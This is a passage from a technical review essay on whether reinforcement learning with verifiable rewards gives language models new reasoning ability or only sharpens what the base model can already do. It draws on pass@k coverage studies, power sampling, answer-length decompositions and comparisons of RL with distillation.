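Ord is mainly concerned with cost. A developer pays for a training run once, but someone pays for a longer answer every time the model gives one. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* (2026) accepts much of the analysis but argues that the price of any given level of capability falls quickly, so the burden may not last. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes using the term "inference scaling" only when performance rises because the model's cost rises relative to a person's cost for the same task. Ord's three cases meet this definition because the answers get longer while the problems stay the same. Neither reply changes the split in the table.

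### Why an earlier estimate came out at half

Anson Ho and Arden Berg used the same pair of Claude models two months before Ord, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. They measured the gain in computation instead of points. They fitted a curve relating pretraining computation to test score for a family of models, used it to estimate how much pretraining computation the older model would have needed to match the reasoning model, and divided this by the amount it actually had. This ratio, which they call the compute-equivalent gain, was around 10 for the Claude pair, within a range from 1 to 100.

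To separate the effects of training and answer length, Ho and Berg treated the gain from 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as the effect of training, and the further gain from turning on extended thinking as the effect of length. The two effects multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2-fold from each.

But 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with extended thinking switched off. Ho and Berg mention this as a source of uncertainty and count its effect as part of the training share, whereas Ord counts it as part of the length share. On Ord's line for MATH level 5, answers two to three times as long score 6 to 9 points higher. If those points were counted as training, as Ho and Berg do, training would account for roughly 12 to 15 of the 34 points, between a third and a half. Most of the disagreement on this test therefore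 seems to come from whether each analysis attributes the effect of the extra tokens to training or to length. Ord's choice is the right one for the length-matched gap as defined above.

### What the decomposition assumes

Anthropic has not confirmed that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Ho and Berg infer it from the company's description of 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an "upgraded version" of the older model. Ord notes that if the upgrade included other improvements, they would inflate the gain at equal length, and the true effect of reinforcement learning there would be smaller than 6 points. That is correct for the 6 points, but attributing the other 28 to reinforcement learning is less safe, because better pretraining might also have helped the model use long answers.

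3.5 Sonnet, which Ord calls the base model, is an instruction-tuned model like DeepSeek-V3, and its training may have included some reinforcement learning. The newer model's reasoning training may have combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on reasoning traces, as Ho and Berg say OpenAI's did for o1. If so, imitation contributed to the results in both columns of the table. The table compares two generations of post-training and cannot separate the effect of RLVR from that of SFT.

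Ord's estimate also relies on a straight line fitted to a handful of settings of one model, which he extends to answers less than half as long as the shortest ones in the data. Nobody tested 3.7 Sonnet with answers that short. A straight line must eventually fail because scores cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. This matters most on the mock AIME, where the older model scores close to zero. Ord tried S-shaped curves there and found that the gain at equal length remained substantially smaller than the gain from longer answers, whichever curve he fitted. I expect better data to change the exact shares, but on mathematics they would have to change a lot for the gain at equal length to become the larger one.

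### Whether using a long answer is itself a learned skill

The older model may be unable to do anything useful with 30 times as many tokens, in which case the 28 points are also a product of training. This is the main objection to reading the table as "reinforcement learning added only 6 points." Ord himself writes that the training teaches the model to use long chains of reasoning productively, but claims that the benefit arrives only if someone pays for them. How much of the benefit depends on training depends on how well the untrained or older model could do with the same token budget.

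Majority voting is the simplest way to use that budget. The model answers the same problem many times, and its most common final answer is the one scored. On the 2024 contest problems, 16 answers from GPT-4o take about 11,400 tokens, more than R1 uses for one answer, but DeepSeek's researchers found that voting over 16 answers barely improved GPT-4o's score. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3 to 13.4 percent, while R1 scores 79.8 percent with a single answer. The researchers attribute the difference to the fact that a model can return to an earlier mistake within one long chain of reasoning but cannot build on earlier attempts when it writes each short answer separately.

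The choice of GPT-4o favours this argument. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained more from the same procedure, rising from 16.0 to 26.7 percent, but was still 53 points behind R1. DeepSeek-V3 would have been a closer comparison because it shares R1's base.

Voting also fails when a model's most common answer is wrong, which has little to do with the length of its reasoning. Suppose a model reaches the correct answer in 30 percent of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 40 percent. More votes then make the wrong answer more likely to win. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) calls this a stable but incorrect consensus. A poor voting result therefore shows that correct answers are not the most common ones, but not whether the model sometimes finds them. Voting over 64 answers raises R1's score from 79.8 to 86.7 percent, so repeated attempts can still help a model that reasons at length.

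### Better single answers without training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found a more effective use for the extra computation. Their method needs no training and no answer checker. It relies only on the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer x, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. They aim to draw answers from the power distribution

$$p_\alpha(x)=\frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'}p(x')^\alpha}$$

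with α = 4. If one answer is twice as probable as another under the base model, it becomes 2⁴ = 16 times as probable under the power distribution. This is a direct test of the view that RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more likely, since raising the power does that and nothing else.

Lowering the sampling temperature resembles sampling from the power distribution, but it sharpens each token choice separately instead of sharpening the probabilities of whole answers. Suppose a model starts with A 40 percent of the time and always finishes the same way. The other 60 percent of the time it starts with B and splits evenly between two endings, so each of those answers has a probability of 30 percent. With an exponent of 4, low-temperature sampling gives A a probability of only 16 percent, because 0.4⁴ is much smaller than 0.6⁴. The power distribution gives A a probability of 61 percent, because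 0.4⁴ is larger than 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴. It therefore favours a first step that leads to one highly probable solution.

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible answers, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, a procedure that reaches the target through many small random revisions. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm then picks a random position in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps the new version with probability

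$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(x')^\alpha\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^\alpha\,q(x'\mid x)}\right\}$$

where x is the old version, x′ the new one, and q the probability of proposing one from the other. After ten such attempts it moves on to the next block.

They compared the results with models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks, which the training did not cover. The scores are percentages:

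| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

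For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling recovers 25.2 of the 28.9 points that GRPO adds on MATH-500, or 87 percent. Low temperature alone, which takes less compute, recovers 19.4 points. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO, 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is weak evidence about sampling because GRPO made that model worse at programming. The Qwen results on HumanEval, where power sampling leads by 4 and 6 points, are a fairer measure.

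Answer length explains almost none of GRPO's lead over the base model on MATH-500, the opposite of what Ord found for Claude. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averages 600 tokens per answer, the GRPO model 671 and power sampling 679. GRPO's lead shrinks to 9.5 points if the base model samples at low temperature. A short RLVR run on a small model can still raise the score without making answers much longer, so Ord's shares do not apply to every use of reinforcement learning.

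Even at equal answer length, power sampling takes more computation than ordinary sampling because it discards most of the tokens it generates. Karan and Du estimate that it generates N·T/(4B) times as many tokens, where N is the number of revisions per block, T is the answer length in tokens and B is the block size in tokens. With their settings, this is 10 × 679/(4 × 192) ≈ 8.84. The multiplier grows with answer length, so at R1's average of 8,793 tokens, the same settings would generate about 114 times as many tokens as a single ordinary answer.

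### Follow-ups in 2026

Several groups have tried to reduce the computation the method needs. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated revisions with estimates from sampled continuations, and reports a running time 2.5 to 3.5 times that of ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) develops many partial answers in parallel and matches or beats the original sampler in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the revisions on tokens where the model's predictions are uncertain.

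Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that these samplers reach the power distribution. In their test of the parallel method, the effective number of partial answers fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final set came from only 6 distinct beginnings. A much simpler procedure, which periodically keeps and copies the partial answers that are most probable under the base model, reproduced most of the gains. Talwar and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to match the power distribution more closely, but the improvement over low-temperature sampling was noisy and depended on the model and the task. The gains seem to come from selecting probable answers, regardless of the exact target distribution.

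Power sampling, which makes a base model's probable answers more probable, falls more clearly short of reinforcement learning on harder problems, even with much more computation per answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares power sampling from Qwen3-4B-Base with the same model trained with GRPO and no SFT, limiting both to 8,192 tokens per answer. On MATH-500, power sampling raised the score from 71.1 to 73.5 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6 percent, ordinary sampling 10.0 and the trained model 23.1. On AIME 2025, power sampling scored 13.8 percent, about the same as taking the most probable token each time, while the trained model scored 22.9. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 percent.

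Zhang and colleagues then looked for the token choices responsible for the trained model's higher accuracy. They generated answers with the base model, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which was at about 4 percent of tokens. Across 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model alone solved 10.0 percent, the base model with substitutions 18.4 percent, and the trained model 19.3 percent. The substitutions therefore recovered 90.5 percent of the gain, with a 95 percent interval from 77 to 109 percent. They also nearly doubled the length of the answers, from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504.

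This supports the objection to Ord's split, because the longer answers and the higher score came from the same learned choices. It also somewhat supports the view that reinforcement learning draws on what the base model can already do, since the base model wrote the other 96 percent of the text. The procedure has to run the trained model at every step, so it is useful for diagnosis but cannot replace training. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35 percent of the gain with no other intervention. Fixed rules for inserting reflective words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices.

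## The gap when many attempts are allowed

Majority voting gives a model credit only for its most common answer. A more generous test lets the model answer each problem k times and counts the problem as solved if at least one answer is correct. The resulting score is pass@k, and the gap at k attempts is

$$\Delta_k=\text{pass@}k(\text{model trained with RLVR})-\text{pass@}k(\text{starting model})$$

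At k = 1, this is the ordinary gap. At large k, it compares the two models' coverage, meaning the set of problems each can solve within k attempts. If RLVR mainly makes existing solutions more likely, the starting model should catch up as k grows, because it only needs more attempts to find the same solutions. If RLVR adds ability, part of the gap should remain.

### How two curves can cross

Suppose a model solves problem i with probability p_i in one attempt. It fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p_i)^k, so over N problems

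$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Testers don't know p_i and have to estimate the score from samples. They draw n answers to each problem, with n at least as large as k, and count the correct ones, c_i. They then calculate how often a random choice of k of those n answers would include a correct one:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-\binom{n-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

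The denominator is the number of ways to choose k answers, and the numerator is the number of ways to choose k wrong ones. With 4 answers, 1 of them correct, there are 6 possible pairs and 3 contain only wrong answers, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. This estimator is unbiased, meaning it gives the true value on average. Putting the observed success rate of 0.25 into the first formula is simpler, but it gives 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44 here and is too low on average.

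One model can score higher than another when each gets a single attempt per problem, but lower when each gets many. For example, on a test of two problems, a base model might solve the easier one with probability 0.5 and the harder one with probability 0.02. After reinforcement learning, those probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.001.

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
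| 1 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The curves cross between 3 and 4 attempts. Beyond that point both models almost always solve the easier problem, so they differ only on the harder one. The trained model can still solve the harder problem, and would nearly always do so within 4,096 attempts. Coverage depends on the number of attempts allowed, and a crossing shows that the trained model succeeds even less often on some problems that were rarely solved before training.

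### Where base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, drew such curves for many pairs of models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. They paired each with the SimpleRL-Zoo model that another group had trained from it with GRPO. They also included two models with strong AIME results, Oat-Zero and the 32-billion-parameter DAPO model. The tests ranged from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, to AIME 2024. For coding and for mathematics problems with images, the starting models were instruction-tuned or distilled, because pure reinforcement learning from a base model tends to be unstable on those tasks.

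Both models in a pair received the same prompt, with no worked examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens at a sampling temperature of 0.6. Yue and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem on most of the larger tests and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

The reinforcement-trained models led at one attempt, but the base models overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained counterpart by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, Oat-Zero and the DAPO model led by nearly 30 points at one attempt but eventually fell behind. The coding and image tests showed the same pattern.

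Each curve is noisiest at its right-hand end. Yue and colleagues set n equal to the largest k, so the score there uses every sampled answer at once, and each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. A single lucky answer can move the AIME score by more than 3 points.

They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 other problems from it and on MATH-500. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256, in percent, over the course of training.

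| Steps | Training problems | New Omni-MATH problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Most of the useful learning happened in the first 150 steps, when coverage hardly changed. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new problems, where coverage fell by more than 4 points. This seems to come from training too long on a small set of problems, and it may not happen with a larger set.

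Yue and colleagues write that base models overtake the trained ones on all benchmarks as k increases, but the results of their comparison of six reinforcement learning algorithms are less consistent. On MATH-500, all six had a final pass@256 between 96.4 and 97.4 percent, slightly above the base model's 96.2. On the new Omni-MATH problems, three of the six matched or slightly exceeded the base model. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so it is fairer to say that coverage stayed about the same in the shorter runs.

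The same comparison suggests that a method that only redistributes probability could still raise pass@1 much further. The best of the six algorithms raised pass@1 on the new problems from 10.2 to 28.1 percent, while the untrained model could solve 69.1 percent of them within 256 attempts. Training closed about 30 percent of the gap between the untrained model's success rate with one attempt and its rate with 256.

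Less varied output explains only part of the loss of coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. Generating 32 answers per training problem instead of 8 also helped a little. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

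### From the curves to "no new ability"

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model bounds what current RLVR can achieve. To get from the curves to that conclusion, one has to accept four premises:

1. With enough attempts, the base model solves at least as many problems as the trained model, including nearly all of the same ones.
2. When the base model gives a correct final answer, it has usually reasoned correctly.
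3. A model that finds a solution once in hundreds of attempts already has the ability that the solution requires.
4. The training runs tested are typical of what RLVR can do.

On two benchmarks, almost all the problems that the trained models solved were ones their starting models also solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the SimpleRL-Zoo model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed. Testing the more general claim that coverage does not grow requires other models and tasks, which the 2026 experiments below provide.

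### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would have about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1024) of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model doesn't guess so evenly, but lucky guesses can still account for a good deal of AIME coverage at 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the reasoning for problems that a model got right in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18. Among the hardest of these, the base model had a sound solution to 5 of 6, after they set aside one unclear case, and the trained model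 to 4 of 6. So the base model's rare successes were mostly real, but the AIME check covers very few problems.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, automated the check. Their measure, CoT-pass@k, uses the same estimator but replaces c_i with the number of answers in which both the final result and the reasoning ("chain of thought") are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from a later version of R1 judged each solution several times. They reported results for three rules, which accepted a solution if any, most or all of the verdicts were favourable.

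Wen and colleagues compared the DAPO model with its base, Qwen2.5-32B. On ordinary pass@k, the base model again caught up. On CoT-pass@k, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. MATH-500 and AMC 2023 showed little difference, because the base model solves those problems with sound reasoning within a few attempts. On Minerva, training brought no improvement. They attribute this to a mismatch between Minerva, which contains many physics problems with free-form answers, and DAPO's training problems, which were all mathematics with whole-number answers.

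They also give a reason why rewarding the final answer should improve the reasoning. Suppose one solution in five is sound, and that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 30 percent. The average reward is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Under GRPO, a sound solution gets an average advantage of (0.90 − 0.42)/0.49 ≈ +0.97 and a faulty one gets −0.24. Training therefore favours sound reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. The argument applies to the training problems and assumes that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does. It also assumes that the model already produces some sound solutions, so by itself it fits the view that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely.

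When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose slowly from the first steps onward. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy training problems correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those answers still contained flawed reasoning.

The result on AIME weakens the premise that a correct answer from the base model implies correct reasoning. How much it does so depends on the judge, which may be biased toward the orderly style of a trained model's solutions. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but they tested only one finished pair of models, and only in mathematics. The objection that a correct answer may come from faulty reasoning is weaker in programming, where Yue and colleagues found the same crossing, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of hidden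 tests by luck.

### What a rare success counts for

A success rate of one in several hundred is of little use to someone who can't check the answers. A user with an automatic check, as in programming, can generate many answers and keep one that passes. Raising the rate from 2 to 90 percent is therefore a large practical gain for users who can't check answers, and it saves time for those who can do so automatically. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to probe a model's limits, not its practical value.

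They supplement the counts with a measure called perplexity, which shows how well one model predicts another's text:

$$\text{PPL}=\big(q_1\,q_2\cdots q_T\big)^{-1/T}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, and q_t is the probability that the predicting model assigns to token t, given the problem and the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction. Yue and colleagues took 16 of the trained model's answers to each of two AIME problems and calculated their perplexity under the base model. Because the values resembled those of the base model's own most typical answers, the researchers infer that the base model was already likely to write such solutions.

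Two problems are too little evidence for a general conclusion, and an average over tokens can hide the few choices that matter. If the base model gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the answer's perplexity is 1.11. If the probability is instead 0.1 at 40 of those tokens, the perplexity rises only to 1.21, but the whole answer becomes about 10³⁸ times less probable. In the substitution experiment described in the previous section, Zhang and colleagues found that the trained model's choices at about 4 percent of tokens recovered most of its gain. Low perplexity therefore shows that the base model assigns high probability to most of a solution, but not that it would combine the parts into a complete solution.

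### Longer training and harder starting points

The runs that Yue and colleagues examined were fairly short and mostly used problems that the base model could sometimes solve. Liu, Diao and colleagues suspected that earlier runs had covered only a single subject and stopped before the model could explore enough. Their 2025 training method, ProRL, runs reinforcement learning for much longer and on more subjects. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProRL widened coverage on tasks where the starting model did poorly, particularly puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated problems. Wen and colleagues point out that the ProRL researchers also acknowledge that pass@k fell in some cases. The ProRL evidence therefore supports an exception to the pattern that Yue and colleagues found rather than a general reversal of it.

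Longer training requires intervention. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from an overlapping team, describes a run whose Codeforces scores dropped sharply when the team continued it unchanged. In other cases, progress stopped while the model suddenly moved far from its reference model. To remedy this, the team reset the reference model used for the KL penalty and the internal state of the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights. The 450-step run of Yue and colleagues used no KL penalty and only 2,000 problems, so its falling coverage may be weak evidence about long runs of this kind.

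For a cleaner test, Sun and colleagues used tasks on which the starting model never succeeds. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 online game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One type of component removes the front colour and uses it to choose the robot's path, and another adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text notation for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no solution could have been in the model's training data. In the puzzle family they call HAS, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

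Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. If all the puzzles were equally hard, zero successes in 12,800 attempts would put its success rate below about 1 in 4,000, with 95 percent confidence. Ordinary GRPO failed, as one would expect, because a group of wrong answers gives no signal. Sun and colleagues therefore trained in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a factory passed. The model learned to pass more of them, but it solved fewer than 1 percent of the puzzles completely.
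2. The reward then became 1 for passing every test case and 0 otherwise. For about 450 steps the success rate stayed below 1 percent, and then it climbed abruptly to nearly 100 percent.

The finished model solved all of the test puzzles. Its training used no worked solutions, and the starting model would not have got the same result in any realistic number of attempts. This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, at least in the sense that matters to a user. One can still describe the training as a long series of small shifts in probability, each starting from something the model occasionally did, but then making existing behaviour more likely is also a way to acquire new skills.

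The method doesn't always work. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, the partial reward rose modestly and levelled off, and the model never solved a puzzle completely. Practice on related puzzles about matching patterns could replace the partial reward in preparing the model for HAS, but practice on equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers could not. In another experiment, with programs that simulate bouncing balls, the trained model could combine skills it had practised separately, solving 60 to 70 percent of problems for some new combinations. It solved almost none of the problems that required a different idea, such as trajectories that repeat perfectly.

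Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, add solutions from a stronger model to reinforcement training. Their method repeats a cycle three times. The model first attempts every training problem 256 times, with three random seeds, which sorts the problems by how soon a correct answer appears. The stronger model then supplies worked solutions to 20 problems, ten that the model first solves after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that are just too hard for it to solve in 256. After a small round of SFT on these solutions, GRPO continues on problems of suitable difficulty.

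Across five starting models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, this raised mean pass@256 on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The ordinary RLVR result agrees with Yue and colleagues. The 9.8-point gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the worked solutions contain information from another model. About 60 worked solutions over the whole procedure were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

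### When coverage rises and when it falls

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found results in both directions in one set of experiments. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT, each with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems. A second Qwen run added 5,000 coding problems. Every run lasted 200 steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 answers to each problem. They then drew 1,024 answers per test problem at a temperature of 0.7, with a limit of 16,384 tokens.

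The evaluation used 377 problems from CodeContests, a programming-contest dataset. BoxNet, a planning task from Reasoning Gym, requires a sequence of moves that brings coloured boxes to their targets. Each cell shows pass@1 and pass@1024 in percent.

| Test | Qwen, base | Qwen, mathematics | Qwen, mathematics and code | Gemma, start | Gemma, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 / 97.8 | 87.1 / 96.6 | 88.1 / 95.8 | 81.3 / 94.8 | 82.7 / 94.4 |
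| AIME 2024 | 15.7 / 90.0 | 33.5 / 83.3 | 44.4 / 86.7 | 24.4 / 80.0 | 27.8 / 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 / 76.7 | 24.0 / 83.3 | 31.2 / 90.0 | 18.1 / 66.7 | 20.5 / 60.0 |
| CodeContests | 19.7 / 63.1 | 25.8 / 63.7 | 31.6 / 60.5 | 23.3 / 55.7 | 21.2 / 54.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 / 100.0 | 46.0 / 97.5 | 45.4 / 98.5 | 39.0 / 97.0 | 38.6 / 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 / 34.0 | 9.9 / 51.0 | 11.2 / 67.0 | 9.1 / 16.0 | 7.3 / 30.0 |

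The most common result, as in the earlier study, is higher pass@1 with lower pass@1024. But coverage rose for both families on BoxNet and for both Qwen runs on AIME 2025, so the starting model does not always catch up.

The GPQA Diamond result deserves less weight than other entries in the table. Each question has four choices, so 16 random guesses would include the right one 99 percent of the time. The base model's perfect score at 1,024 attempts is therefore not evidence that it knows physics or chemistry.

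The AIME results are nearly as fragile. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model trained on mathematics failed to solve two problems that the base model had solved, one in 3 of its 1,024 attempts and the other in 1. On AIME 2025, it solved two that the base model had not, one 24 times and the other once. Random guessing would produce about one correct answer in 1,024 attempts, so only the problem solved 24 times clearly reflects more than luck. Cheng and colleagues calculate p = 0.5 for each year, so changes of this size are compatible with chance. The fall on AIME 2024 and the rise on AIME 2025 therefore don't show that reinforcement learning affects performance on the two tests differently.

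The result on BoxNet, a task neither model had trained on, is much more convincing. The number of problems solved rose from 34 to 51 out of 100, a difference of about two and a half standard errors even without accounting for the fact that both models faced the same problems. Adding code to the training raised the number to 67. On one problem, the original Gemma model failed all 1,024 attempts and the trained one succeeded in 749. In the two answers the researchers compared, both plans were in the required format, but the original model's plan delivered only one of three boxes.

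Gemma also reversed the usual trade-off on BoxNet, where its pass@1 fell while its coverage nearly doubled. It lost 2,819 correct answers on the 16 problems it could solve before training and gained 1,011 on 14 problems it previously could not solve.

The Qwen model trained on mathematics and code failed 22 CodeContests programming problems that the base model had solved, and solved 12 that the base model had not. One of the lost problems asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training, every program ran out of time, and a drop from 37 percent to zero is too large to be bad luck in sampling.

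### Why rare successes decide the direction

Cheng and colleagues explain how one training method can have both effects by dividing problem solving into two steps, in which the language model picks a strategy from a fixed collection and then carries it out. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning favours the strategies that work on the training problems, and this effect carries over to other problems to the extent that they resemble the training problems. The favoured strategies keep the same probabilities relative to one another as in the base model. Performance on a test problem improves if the favoured strategies suit it and worsens if the only strategies that work on it are among those that training has made rarer.

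Their theorem says that coverage at N attempts depends mainly on problems with a success rate of around 1/N. Problems that a model solves half the time don't matter, because both models solve them within a few attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the theorem gives conditions such as these:

- Coverage falls by more than 5 points if training removes every workable strategy for at least a tenth of the problems, and the base model's success rate was above 0.36 percent on all but 2.5 percent of them.
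- Coverage rises by more than 2.5 points if the base model succeeded less than once in 4,096 attempts on at least a tenth of the problems, and training lifts the rate above 0.36 percent on all but 2.5 percent of them.

The theorem fits the contrast between MATH-500, where the base model already solves almost every problem and has little to gain, and BoxNet, where it fails most problems even in 1,024 attempts. It relies on strong simplifications, including the assumption that a suitable strategy always leads to a correct answer. Under the theorem's assumptions, coverage can grow even though training adds no new strategies. Wider coverage at 1,024 attempts therefore does not prove that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because it may only change the probability of strategies the model already had.

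Cheng and colleagues tried to observe the strategies directly. They took 240 questions from six tests in mathematics, science and programming and collected 16 answers to each from the Qwen base model and from the version trained on mathematics. A language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, described the approach in every answer and grouped the answers to each question by approach, without information about which model had written them. Two answers shared a "route" if they represented the problem in the same way and used the same main idea. A stronger model checked the labels.

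The base model used an average of 3.24 routes per question and the trained model used 2.66. The difference of 0.58 has a 95 percent interval from 0.38 to 0.78, so the narrowing is well established. On one programming question, the base model's answers followed three routes, while all 16 of the trained model's answers used the most common and efficient one.

Of the trained model's answers, 12.7 percent took a route absent from the 16 base answers to the same question. On another programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search. These routes may not be new, because 16 answers are a small sample. A route that the base model takes 5 percent of the time will be missing from 16 answers in 44 percent of cases, and a second batch from the base model would also contain some routes that the first lacked. The 12.7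 percent is therefore an upper limit on the share of answers that took new routes, and the true share could be far smaller.

### Coverage after imitation

Yue and colleagues found that distillation widened coverage but RLVR did not. They compared four versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B: the base model, Alibaba's instruction-tuned model, the RLVR-trained Oat-Zero, and a distilled model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The distilled model's pass@k curve stayed well above the base model's at every k, whereas Oat-Zero's lead over the base model disappeared as k increased. Yue and colleagues conclude that the distilled model learned new ways of reasoning from its teacher.

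This comparison gives imitation an advantage unrelated to the training rule. The distilled model learned from the solutions of R1, a far larger model already trained with reinforcement learning, while Oat-Zero learned only from its own attempts. The result shows that imitating a strong model can widen coverage, but we don't know from it what imitating a weaker one would do. Cheng and colleagues also trained both of their starting models by SFT on solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, but they measured pass@1024 only for the starting models and the reinforcement-trained ones.

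*RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (ICLR 2026) examines both methods on mathematics problems, using models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. It groups each model's sampled solutions into distinct lines of reasoning. Reinforcement learning mainly reduced the number of distinct incorrect lines, while SFT on reasoning traces increased the number of correct ones. These results agree with the narrowing that Cheng and colleagues observed and with the distilled model's wider coverage. However, more correct lines of reasoning do not necessarily mean more solved problems, because the additional lines may be for problems the model could already solve.

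## How far imitation gets, depending on whose reasoning is imitated

The examples used to train an "SFT model" can come from different sources. The distilled model whose coverage grew was trained on solutions from R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning. A developer could instead collect solutions from people or from an ordinary instruction-tuned model, or have a model write its own solutions and keep the correct ones. The training rule is the same in each case, but the results differ so much that no single figure can describe the gap between SFT and RLVR.

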